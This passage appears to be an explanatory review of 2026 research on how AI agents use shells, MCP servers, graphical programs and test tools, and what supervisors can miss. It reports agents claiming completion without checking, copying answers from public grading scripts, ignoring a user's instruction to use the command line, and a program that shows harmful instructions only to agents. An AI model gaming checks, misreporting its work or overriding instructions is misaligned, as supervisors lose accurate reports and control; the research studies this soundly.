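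A model also sorted the failed runs by cause. In TheAgentCompany, agents with a shell most often failed because they declared a task complete without checking it. Agents with only typed tools mostly left work unfinished or ran into access problems. Because the agents with only typed tools failed more often overall, this breakdown doesn't show that a shell makes unverified claims more common. But it suggests that a supervisor who switches to the better-scoring interface should expect fewer visible failures and check reports of success more carefully.

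A shell also gives agents more ways to cheat. While developing the experiment, the researchers found that some agents with shell access copied answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, and others read files about the simulated coworkers instead of contacting them. They blocked both shortcuts before the reported runs. They recommend Bash where an organisation can isolate whatever the agent runs, and programs limited to approved tools where security rules require a fixed list of tools.

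Agents may not use the interface that their user asks for. CircleCI added a button that copies a prompt telling an agent to diagnose a failed build with a particular `circleci` command, but more customers clicked the button than ran the command. In *When MCP is present, it always wins*, Sandoval (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on this task under ten conditions, with 27 samples each. The conditions varied the available tools and whether the prompt told the agent to use the command line. When CircleCI's MCP server was available, the agent almost always used it, even when told to use the command line. Without MCP, it tended to call CircleCI's web API directly.

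When Sandoval asked why, the agent said the API gave it structured data without an interactive login. The command-line tool was already logged in and could also return JSON, but the prompt didn't include either fact. Adding both, along with example commands, raised use of the tool from 0% to 100% of sessions, apparently in the tests without MCP. When MCP was available, the agent still preferred MCP.

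Sandoval attributes this preference to the MCP tools' schemas, which are already in the model's context. That is plausible, but a preference learned in training would produce the same result. The reported results also don't show which interface led to better diagnoses. Until the cause is known, a supervisor who needs the agent to use a particular command, perhaps because it has a dry-run option, should disable the MCP server instead of relying on an instruction.

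### Agents that operate graphical programs

Some programs have neither a command line nor an MCP server, so agents have to use their windows and menus. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. One group could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard, while the other could make changes only through ready-made commands for each application. The best screen-based agent, running GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks, compared with 48.2% for the best command-line agent, which ran the newer GPT-5.5.

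The commands were the main weakness, because they could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the tests checked. Success rose to 69.3% after the researchers added missing commands, but this figure is an upper bound because they used the tests' own checks to decide what to add. Still, it fits the results from Mak and colleagues, where the typed tools also covered less than the alternative. An interface's coverage may matter more than whether it consists of commands, tools or buttons.

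The ready-made commands also failed in less obvious ways. In some runs a command didn't do what its documentation described, so an agent could follow the instructions and still produce the wrong file. In others, the agent had to supply a name that the graphical program would have filled in by default, and guessed wrong.

In *From Imperative to Declarative*, Wang, Li and Chen (2026) kept the graphical programs but changed how the model controls them. In PowerPoint, making the background of every slide blue takes six clicks in the right order. With their interface, the model writes `visit(["Blue", "Apply to All"])`, and ordinary software works out the clicks. The model moves a scrollbar by giving its final position instead of dragging it. Like a well-designed command, this kind of request is safe to repeat, because setting a scrollbar to 80% twice leaves it at 80%.

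On tasks in Microsoft Office, the interface raised GPT-5's success rate from 44.4% to 74.1%. In successful runs, the average number of model calls fell from 8.16 to 4.61. When Wang and colleagues gave the model the extra information about the menus without the new interface, its success rate was 42.0%, so the gain came from the interface. Preparing an application takes about one and a half working days of manual effort, and the result works only for one version of the application. Freehand drawing and other work that depends on exact positions still require ordinary mouse actions.

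The software between the agent and the screen can also report success too early. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the application cua reported a successful keypress before the screen had updated, so the agent's next screenshot still showed the old state. The paper collected 335 failures in 40 open-source applications, and 119 of the failures produced wrong behaviour without stopping the program. The researchers confirmed 99 of the 335 from bug reports and found the rest by looking for the same mistakes in the other applications. The counts therefore show that these mistakes are widespread, but not how often users encounter them.

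Shao and colleagues also built MalvaGuard, a static checker, which examines a program's code without running it. It finds each place where the program reads the screen, calls the model or performs an action, and checks the nearby code for the necessary safeguard. After a click, for example, the code should check that the page has changed. If the safeguard is missing, MalvaGuard reports a defect and suggests what kind of check to add.

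The researchers tested MalvaGuard on 20 other applications with 112 known defects. It reported 150 defects, of which 86 were real, so 57.3% of its reports were correct and it found 76.8% of the known defects. It caught every case in some categories, such as actions in a format the program couldn't read, because the missing check belonged right next to the faulty line. It did worse when the safeguard involved several files. In the web agent Skyvern, it correctly flagged code that marked an action as completed without looking at the page again, but it also flagged a harmless pause in code that recovers from errors.

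A developer who reviews those 150 reports wastes time on 64 of them, which seems acceptable before a release. If the checker reports nothing, the software may still have defects, because it missed about a quarter of the known ones. A similar checker for command-line tools could look for code that prompts the user without first testing for a terminal.

### What a separate agent mode hides

When a tool detects an agent and changes its output, a supervisor who runs the same command at a terminal sees different output from the agent. For example, Vitest's *Reporters* describes a minimal format that turns on automatically for coding agents and contains only failed tests and their errors. The format omits the summary, with its counts of passed and skipped tests, and anything that passing tests print.

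This saves tokens but removes evidence. Suppose a careless edit causes half the tests to be skipped and the rest pass. A person would see the number of skipped tests in the summary. The agent would see no failures and exit code zero, just as after a complete run, and could report that all tests pass without knowing that half were skipped. Bun also hides the lines for passed and skipped tests from agents but keeps the summary, which is a better compromise.

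Other quiet modes carry similar risks. magarcia warns that a short format for Jest, another test runner, omits the details of failures by default unless more than 20 tests fail. Speakeasy's `--quiet` option removes informational messages and, according to Speakeasy, leaves the success or failure status, output paths and error details. That list doesn't include warnings, which the company's validator can give even for a document it accepts.

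A separate mode for agents can change the result of a run. One user reported that Vitest 4.1.2 turned off colours for agents through a library that the user's own program also relied on, so a test that expected coloured text passed when a person ran it and failed inside Claude Code. A malicious program could also use agent detection to print harmful instructions only when an agent runs it, so a person who tried the program first would see nothing suspicious.

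Supervisors can reduce these problems by keeping the agent's exact output and a full record of the same run. Vitest can produce both at once:

`npx vitest run --reporter=minimal --reporter=json`

The agent gets a short version of the test results, and the complete results go to `.vitest/json/output.json`, where a supervisor or script can check how many tests ran.
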